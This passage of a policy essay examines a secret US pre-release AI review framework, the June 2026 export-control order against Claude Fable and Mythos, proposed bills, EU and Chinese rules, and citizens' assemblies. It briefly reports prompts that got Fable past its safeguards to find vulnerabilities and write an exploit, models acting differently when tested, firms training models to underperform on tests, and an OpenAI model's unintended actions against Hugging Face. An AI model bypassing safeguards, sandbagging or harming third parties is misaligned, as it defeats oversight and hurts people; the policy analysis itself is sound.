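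The security rules are more definite. During the review, developers and officials must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials encouraged firms to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review and no single office is responsible for it, so a firm or senator who thought a review had gone badly would have trouble working out whom to hold accountable.

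The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Restrictions at that point would achieve little, but the exclusion is hard to defend because testing before release matters most for open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials at the August meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

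An extension would still not cover many of the most capable open models, which come from Chinese firms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist saying that a voluntary American framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. Companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the US government, and Chinese developers have little reason to do so.

Allied governments could not read the framework either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply.

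### The letter and the lawsuit

Groups that seldom agree soon opposed the secrecy. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that more than two dozen organisations had written to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation led the effort. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour small government, signed the letter alongside Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation.

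The signatories argued that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process". They also objected on commercial grounds. Secrecy may help the largest laboratories stay ahead, because firms that know the rules can plan their releases around them, while a small company or an open-source project has to guess. Secrecy may also weaken the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

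On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal bodies for the framework. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone obtain government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued all four bodies on 1 September.

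In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that a company officials reject as a trusted partner cannot learn why. It also contrasts the government's secrecy with the AI industry's response to the attack on Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and outside investigators had published long accounts of what went wrong, but safety researchers still could not tell whether the government's review would test for such behaviour.

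In its complaint, Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for giving or refusing access. It did not request the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged to reveal the framework only "very partly". In a joint report filed with the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as an agreement and reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

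### Thirty records, sixty pages

The Office of the National Cyber Director refused on behalf of all four bodies in a letter on 30 October. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It said it could not separate out even a harmless passage for release. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index sorts the records as follows.

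| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI firms which trusted partners could have a covered model early, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

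The first listed messages about trusted partners date from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing customers for early access while the rules for doing so were still in draft. The government said it had identified the partners from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. A rural hospital that buys nothing from a frontier laboratory may therefore never have been considered, although the order includes rural hospitals among the operators it is meant to protect.

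The draft order is the only record the government offered on the legal authority for the framework. There may be nothing wrong with this, because officials need little authority to make a voluntary request of a company. But if complying is a condition of release, they need much more authority, and the public has no document that explains its source.

The claim about national security is puzzling because that exemption protects properly classified information, and in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. Someone may have classified it later. Or a few of the seven pages may refer to the secret thresholds, in which case the government could black out those lines and release the rest. The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", yet officials had shown the framework to staff from at least half a dozen companies.

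The claim of privilege can also be disputed. The exemption is meant to let officials give frank advice before a decision, and the US Supreme Court held in 1975 that it does not cover the final rules an agency applies. The government can answer that a voluntary framework is not a rule, or that communications with the president have separate protection. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November, and there was still no public version of the framework in early December.

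### How much has to be secret?

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private, but there is a good case for some secrecy. A benchmark stops working once developers can train their models on its questions. A firm that knew the exact threshold could hold its model just below it, or train the model to do badly on the relevant tests. Foreign governments would learn from a detailed test of hacking skill which attacks American officials most fear. Thieves who saw a list of the trusted partners might learn where to find a powerful model that nobody else has yet.

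Companies also need some protection. They are giving the government an unreleased product, sometimes without its safeguards, and they would probably share less if rivals could read the results. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding this material could become targets.

These are all reasons to withhold test questions, exact scores and, at least until release, the names of partners. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the procedure, since knowing how long an appeal takes, for example, would probably not help a foreign hacker. A medical school keeps its examination questions secret but tells students who sets the examination, which subjects it covers and how to appeal. The government could similarly publish which risks it tests for, who conducts the review, how it chooses partners and what happens if officials object to a release.

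Whether to publish thresholds is harder to decide, but publishing a description in words seems safe enough. OpenAI has published definitions of its High and Critical levels. Other laboratories can learn from them roughly what OpenAI worries about, but they could mostly have guessed that. The definitions also let outsiders argue that a level is in the wrong place, whereas nobody outside a small circle can make that argument about the NSA's threshold.

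Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election and refuse its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened. The think tank opposes the administration on most subjects, though it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But if officials did favour their political allies, outsiders would have no way to find out, whether under this administration or a Democratic president who inherited the framework.

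Several reformers have proposed publishing the criteria and having independent people check how firms meet them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would give NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to agree on and publish a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, considerably more than the benchmark in the June order measures.

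This scale could follow the biosafety levels that American health authorities publish for laboratories. Anyone can look up the airlocks and protective suits a laboratory needs to handle Ebola, and this information does not help people make a weapon. AI may be harder to grade than viruses because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A published scale would also tempt firms to build models that score just under the next level.

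The proposal would put independent examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants, to verify that the safeguards exist and work. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, the examiners would not need the company's invitation. Companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

Examiners inside firms would still not check the government's own tests. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to accepting AI's effects on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and a secret benchmark requires the same kind of faith in the NSA. Someone with a security clearance who did not help design the benchmark could check whether it measures what officials think it does, then publish their conclusion without revealing the questions. Congress would be a natural place to start, because its intelligence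 committees already oversee programmes that the public cannot see. Protect Democracy alleged in a September lawsuit that Congress had not seen the framework either.

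## What would a lawful power to stop a release require?

Ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any power to license AI models, his administration used an export-control law to force a company to withdraw two models. The company obeyed within hours, although it thought the officials were wrong. A government needs the right to stop a release as well as the ability, and much of that right depends on procedures the United States does not yet have.

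### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable to the general public with heavy safeguards against hacking, and gave a small group of partners access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that it was unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

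Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

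On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again but did not change the controls on Fable, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The government did not publish the first letter or explain it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, officials gave even the company no specific details of the security concern in writing and described their evidence only orally. They apparently feared that anyone who got past Fable's safeguards could use the underlying model to find unknown flaws and write working attacks, and that foreign intelligence services would do so. If that fear was justified,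 a few weeks of hearings before the order would have been far too slow. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the decision by writing that some things are "more important than revenue cycles" (LBC, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one exploit. It still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the order was an overreaction. But outsiders know about the technical dispute mainly from Anthropic, which lost eighteen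 days of business, and the officials may have had intelligence they could not share.

### An export law applied to a chatbot

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. One authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The department regularly uses private "is-informed" letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) therefore finds nothing new in a private letter, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

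According to Mayer Brown, the department had previously tried to control models' weights, but never a model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked the power. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners regardless of nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

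No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable and sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the export-control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A later challenger would probably have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary statute on judicial review of federal agencies.

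### What the government added, and what it left out

Of the seven questions, the government did best on the one about power. It could also consult classified intelligence, and it did not depend on Anthropic for money or appointments. It had a better mandate than a panel chosen by the firm, because voters had elected the president and Congress had passed the export law. But Congress had probably not meant that law to cover a chatbot, so the extent of the mandate is doubtful.

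The government did worst on giving public reasons and allowing challenges. Customers who lost the model could not read the case against it and had no hearing at which to dispute it. The lack of public reasons also made the government's motives hard to judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a contract dispute, and Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* raised the possibility that the order was political retribution. There is no proof of this, but officials who give no reasons have no good way to answer the suspicion, even if they acted in good faith.

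The way the ban ended raises a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give officials expanded early access to future models, assign staff to work beside government testers and provide computing power for government research. It described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. All may be worthwhile, but a firm that has lost its newest product cannot easily refuse requests, and the public cannot tell whether any of the promises was a condition of getting Fable back.

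Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised Washington's approach as volatile and argued that it undercut global safety. The volatility also did practical harm when the order took Mythos away from organisations that were using it to defend themselves. Two weeks later, the government had to exempt some of them.

The order worked only because Anthropic still held the weights. To stop an open-weight release, officials would have to act before publication, when they have less evidence of harm and companies can more plausibly complain of censorship.

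### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

The next case involved no formal order. OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and expected to launch it openly, but the White House's cybersecurity and science offices raised concerns. On 26 June the company released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved to take part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials approved customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) found it unclear what criteria they used.

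CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which came the next day.

OpenAI agreed, though it said this was not how it preferred to release models. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The delay was a sensible precaution. For thirteen days, testers learned about the model while trusted customers tried it. But a request backed by an unspoken threat is harder to challenge than an order. Legion had a letter to sue over, but a company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and did not get it would have had trouble finding a government decision to contest.

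### Two companies write their own rules

Both companies had already proposed something more formal, OpenAI in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, and Anthropic in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published later that month. They agree that firms should not set the rules alone but disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

| | Order of 12 June | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
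|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Yes, by letter | No; CAISI tests the model and recommends safeguards | Yes, for listed violations; the agency could bar further releases or restrict a model already in use |
| Deadline | None announced | Fixed by statute; the firm may release if CAISI misses it | An emergency restriction could lapse unless a court upheld it |
| Appeal | A lawsuit, with limited grounds | Little to appeal, since the firm decides | Fast judicial review; the agency might have to sue before acting |
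| Published reasons | None | The firm publishes the findings and its response | The firm and outside evaluators publish their assessments |
| Funding | No new money | Permanent funding from Congress for CAISI | Public or pooled money for evaluators |

The evaluations OpenAI proposes would be compulsory only for the most capable models, and only once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. A firm that received a bad report could still release the model, but it would have to disclose the findings and what it had done about them. This would be a large improvement on CAISI's present tests, most of which the public never hears about. But the blueprint also says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", while its proposal would still let each lab decide whether to release its models.

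The deadline weakens the evaluation further, because a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time for lack of staff or computers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore bind firms only as far as CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models.

American merger law has a similar default. The parties to a large merger notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless officials demand more information or persuade a court to intervene. This is tolerable because a court can later make the merged company sell a division. Drug law has the opposite default, so a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its target date. For AI, the default could depend on whether the firm can reverse the release. A service on the firm's own servers could open when the deadline passed, and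 the government could still restrict it later. An open-weight release would have to wait for a decision, but an agency that wanted more time could be required to ask a judge for it, so that officials could not block a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

Anthropic's framework would let an agency veto a release, but only on limited grounds. The agency could do so if the developer had not completed the required reports, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also veto a release if the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

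That limit would make favouritism much harder. It would also have prevented the order of 12 June, unless an evaluator had found the bypass catastrophic. But it makes no use of the government's main advantage, its classified knowledge. If a government scientist recognised a workable pathogen in the answers of a model that the private evaluator had passed, the agency would have no ground to act. Anthropic suggests that a government agency might eventually evaluate models itself, which would solve this problem but bring back much of the discretion the limit was meant to remove.

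The framework's checks also seem to come late for open-weight models. Developers would publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, when they deployed the model. Evaluators would work regularly but not necessarily before each launch. The agency would mostly review models already in use. An obvious amendment would require the outside evaluation, and a short waiting period for agency review, before anyone published the weights of a highly capable model.

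### Three bills with a veto

Members of Congress have gone further than OpenAI, but in proposals that are not law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), there were three major ones by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors, and it went to two House committees. Under the July text, the commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary to run the new office without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department and suggests that the exception is a quirk of drafting. Requiring confirmation would be worthwhile,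 because a public hearing would give such a powerful official a better mandate and some protection from the secretary. Trahan's later revision of the bill would let the government block a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers might not know in advance what would get a model blocked.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three, it is the closest to how the FDA regulates medicines and the best suited to open weights, because a developer could not publish the weights before the regulator approved them. It also gives the regulator the most opportunity to delay harmless models or demand favours.

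The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, whereas GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than six months apart.

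A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers models already running. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading firms to shut down or slow a model, and would require them to build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The firms could comply only for models on their own servers.

Several earlier drafts met objections over their effect on state laws. The Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its effect on state laws would make it do more harm than good. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators in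 September also wanted to override state laws, in exchange for a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so if a federal regulator declined to use its veto, out of caution or under White House pressure, state officials could still enforce their own rules.

### The rules already in force

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report before they deploy a powerful new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so some of a developer's promises are enforceable, unlike those in a voluntary framework. But the law gives the state no power to stop a release, so a firm that honestly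 documented a serious risk could still release the model.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a lawful veto. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations. It can also ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

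The European procedure has much of what the June order lacked. Legislators debated and published the grounds for action, the developer can respond before the Commission fines it, and a court can review the decision. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" and make the developer's promises binding, so a bargain like Anthropic's would at least have a legal form. But the power to withdraw or recall a model applies once it is already on the market, which is too late for open weights.

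China acts earlier. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a firm that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and register with the authorities. In practice, officials expect registration before launch, so it works much like a licence. Under a technical standard from 2024, firms were to compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and show that it refused at least 95% of those tested. The first risk the standard lists is content that violates "core socialist values".

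The Chinese system shows that a government can review large numbers of AI services before their public release. The national regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The system is also the clearest example of a release procedure that officials use to control what people may read. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, so it appears not to cover a firm that only publishes weights for others to download.

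### Capture and political favours

A regulator that relies on an industry for information, staff and money may end up serving that industry. Economists call this capture, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they expect to shape it to their own benefit. This is a concern for AI because OpenAI's experts were available while CAISI tested GPT-5.6, Anthropic has offered the government staff and computing power for its testing, and both companies have drafted model legislation for Congress.

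Under Anthropic's framework, the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random, so that firms could not choose a lenient one. The framework would also spare small companies, since it covers only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. This answers the charge that large firms want rules to crush small rivals. But a small firm with a cheap, dangerous model could still publish the weights without any review. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on computation.

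The risk of regulatory capture is a poor argument for leaving the decision with the developer, because the developer presumably gives too much weight to its own interests, just as a captured regulator would.

Political misuse is the more serious danger, because it could make things worse than they are now. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which seldom agrees with the Center, also saw arbitrary power in the June order and wanted Congress to act.

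Anthropic's remedy would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and, under one option, to go to court before imposing anything. A president could still start a case against a disfavoured company but would have to show a judge some evidence. In a real emergency the agency could act first, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The 12 June order would have been much easier to defend under such a rule. Anthropic would have switched off Fable just as quickly, but the government would have had to produce its evidence within days, to a judge in private if necessary.

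The Center would add mandatory disclosure and possibly a power for Congress to override a restriction. An override would offer limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber and must pass a law, which the president can veto. A president who had ordered a restriction for political reasons would presumably veto the bill to lift it. A safer rule would make every restriction lapse after, say, 60 days unless the agency published new reasons for renewing it and a court agreed.

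### When a release is also speech

Officials could use a power to block AI models to censor them. The Trump administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. China's list of forbidden content shows that this fear is realistic.

American law may also protect publication itself. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop people from publishing something before anyone has judged it unlawful. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting a model's weights is weaker because nobody can read them the way programmers read code, but the Supreme Court has not ruled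 on the question. A developer that published weights for research would have a better claim to protection than one that sold access to a service.

Some vetoes could be lawful even if the Constitution protects model weights as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed officials to review films before release only under strict conditions. The censor had to decide within a short fixed period, go to court to enforce a ban and prove there that the film was unprotected, and the court had to rule promptly. An AI statute could adopt the same conditions, limit the agency's review to dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, and expressly bar it from considering a model's opinions. Those conditions would also have fixed most of the faults in the order of 12 June, which is a reason to adopt them even if weights turn out not to be speech.

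The line between a model's abilities and its opinions is not always clear. A model that gives detailed instructions for making nerve gas is also expressing something, and a very persuasive model might count as either dangerous or eloquent. A legislature could exclude persuasiveness from the grounds for a veto and accept that some harmful models would be released.

### An agency without enough people

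These powers would be of little use without staff who understood the models. OpenAI wants Congress to let CAISI hire quickly, pay competitive salaries and bring in researchers temporarily, as the government did for its semiconductor programme. OpenAI also wants CAISI to have access to classified computers. In June, Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* noted that CAISI's part in the president's plans had no funding without Congress's approval.

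OpenAI argues that new duties should wait until CAISI can perform them. This has some merit, because an agency that misread its tests would block good models, approve bad ones and lose the trust it needed. But the delay also suits OpenAI, and Congress might never fund the agency's work, so it matters a great deal what happens by default when a review is late. If releases go ahead, opponents of regulation can defeat it by cutting the agency's budget. If releases need approval, the same cut would stop every new model, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger budget.

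Fees could reduce this dependence on Congress. American drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992, and in return the agency agreed to meet target dates. Critics say the fees make the agency too eager to please the companies. An AI regulator could reduce that risk by basing the fee on the developer's size, collecting it whatever the outcome, and never negotiating it with an individual firm. With only a handful of major releases a year, the regulator would not need to be large, but it would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

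### Asking a court to halt development

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have gone to court rather than wait for a regulator. On 12 November, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

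A court has several qualities the order of 12 June lacked. It hears both sides, mostly in public, and gives written reasons, and its rulings can be appealed. The companies don't appoint or pay the judge. The suit also lets people outside the industry start the process, whereas under the bills in Congress the regulator would decide whether to act.

California's unfair competition statute is a poor fit, however. It lets judges order a business to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice, and fear of a future catastrophe doesn't count. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court made it easier for nonprofits to sue by holding that an organisation qualifies if it has had to divert resources to counter the practice. Judges may also decline cases under the statute that would require them to settle complex economic policy, such as, it seems,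 whether five companies should stop developing their main product. They tend to see such decisions as the legislature's job.

Warnings from chief executives are better evidence of general danger than of what a particular model will do. A judge without technical staff would have to learn what the model might do from experts hired by the two sides. An order against all AI development would also reach far beyond one release, covering cancer research and translation software as well as cyberweapons. A narrower suit would stand a better chance, such as one asking a court to delay the publication of a specific model's weights until an independent evaluator had tested it. But outsiders could bring that suit only if they learned of the plan in time, and in most places no law requires a developer to announce an open-weight release in advance.

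## Can consulting the public authorise a release?

A developer that had to announce an open-weight release in advance could also consult the public about it. Since 2023, AI firms have asked thousands of people how chatbots should behave, and governments have invited comments on open models. Whether a consultation could authorise a release depends mainly on what happens if people oppose it.

### Asking people and letting them decide

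In the 1960s the US government paid cities to rebuild poor neighbourhoods and told them to involve the residents. Officials called almost anything participation, so *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked eight kinds by how much power they gave residents over the result.

On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, officials hold meetings to win residents over or correct their attitudes. On the next three, they inform residents, ask for their opinions or give them a few seats on a committee, but keep the right to decide. Arnstein calls this tokenism if residents get nothing more. On the top three, residents negotiate as partners, hold most of the votes or run the programme themselves.

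In New Haven, an official told 300 residents that their meeting was itself an example of participation, then asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who was in favour of motherhood. In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents threatened to protest against the city's application for federal money, and won five of the eleven seats on the planning committee and a monthly budget to hire their own experts. The city also had to settle any differences with them before it sent a plan to the council. Arnstein found that residents mostly had to take such power, as cities seldom offered it.

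Consulting people can improve a decision even if they have no power over it. Planners in Denver thought residents who used overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their pay cheques, so the planners agreed to set up credit services instead. A developer might similarly learn from hospital staff about a danger its own testers had missed. But the staff would only be advising the developer unless they could stop the release by refusing permission.

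*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a more precise scale for AI, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. It measures how much of a decision a firm or government has handed over to a democratic process. The paper's example is rules on AI persuasion, but the levels apply equally well to open-weight releases.

| Level | Role of the public process | What it could mean for open weights |
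|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The firm decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the firm, on a question the firm chooses | A citizens' panel gives its views and the firm interprets them |
| 2 | Makes a decision that stands unless the firm overrules it by a procedure set in advance | The panel votes to wait, and the firm waits or uses its published override |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel votes to wait and the firm must wait |
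| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a stated condition arises | Every model above a certain capability goes to a panel |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Public bodies decide which models need a panel and how it works |

A panel can authorise a release at level 3 and above, or perhaps at level 2 if the firm can overrule it only on narrow grounds. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over power is stronger when a decision affects third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. The most dangerous open-weight releases meet these conditions. But Ovadya and colleagues want the process to improve before it gains more power, because a firm that binds itself to a badly informed or unrepresentative panel has to carry out the panel's mistakes.

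### Citizens drawn by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who study a question and recommend an answer. Organisers usually send invitations to thousands of random addresses. They then draw a group from the people who accept, so that it resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members are often paid for their time. They question experts and campaigners with different views, talk in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

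Several recent assemblies have discussed AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. An assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them alongside a survey of 734 residents.

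A deliberative poll also uses a random sample, but researchers compare the participants' opinions before and after the discussion instead of asking for a joint proposal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll from October 2025, in which 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The law does not cover generative models, so the participants were not discussing frontier releases.

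A consultation can invite organised interests instead of choosing participants by lottery. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people in spring 2026, whose recommendations included a proper citizens' assembly. Charities, trade unions and companies often know a lot about a subject, and some answer to members who can replace their leaders. But an open invitation attracts people with time, money or strong views, and misses many people a lottery can reach, who would never answer a government's request for comments.

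The bus driver has a weaker claim to speak for other residents than the lottery may suggest, because they did not choose the driver and cannot dismiss a member whose vote they dislike. Ireland dealt with this problem by combining methods. Its assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum. The assembly helped politicians confront a question they had avoided for years, but the authority for the change came from the referendum.

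Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity, independent of frontier laboratories and national governments, to set the speed of development. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, supports assemblies but argues that supporting them in general does not settle which AI questions they should take on. Speed seems a more suitable question than whether to launch a particular model within days, because an assembly needs months to recruit and inform its members, who would still depend on specialists to interpret the test results. Members could reasonably decide how much risk of catastrophe the benefits of open models would justify, and leave testers to work out whether a given model exceeded that limit.

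### What AI companies have asked

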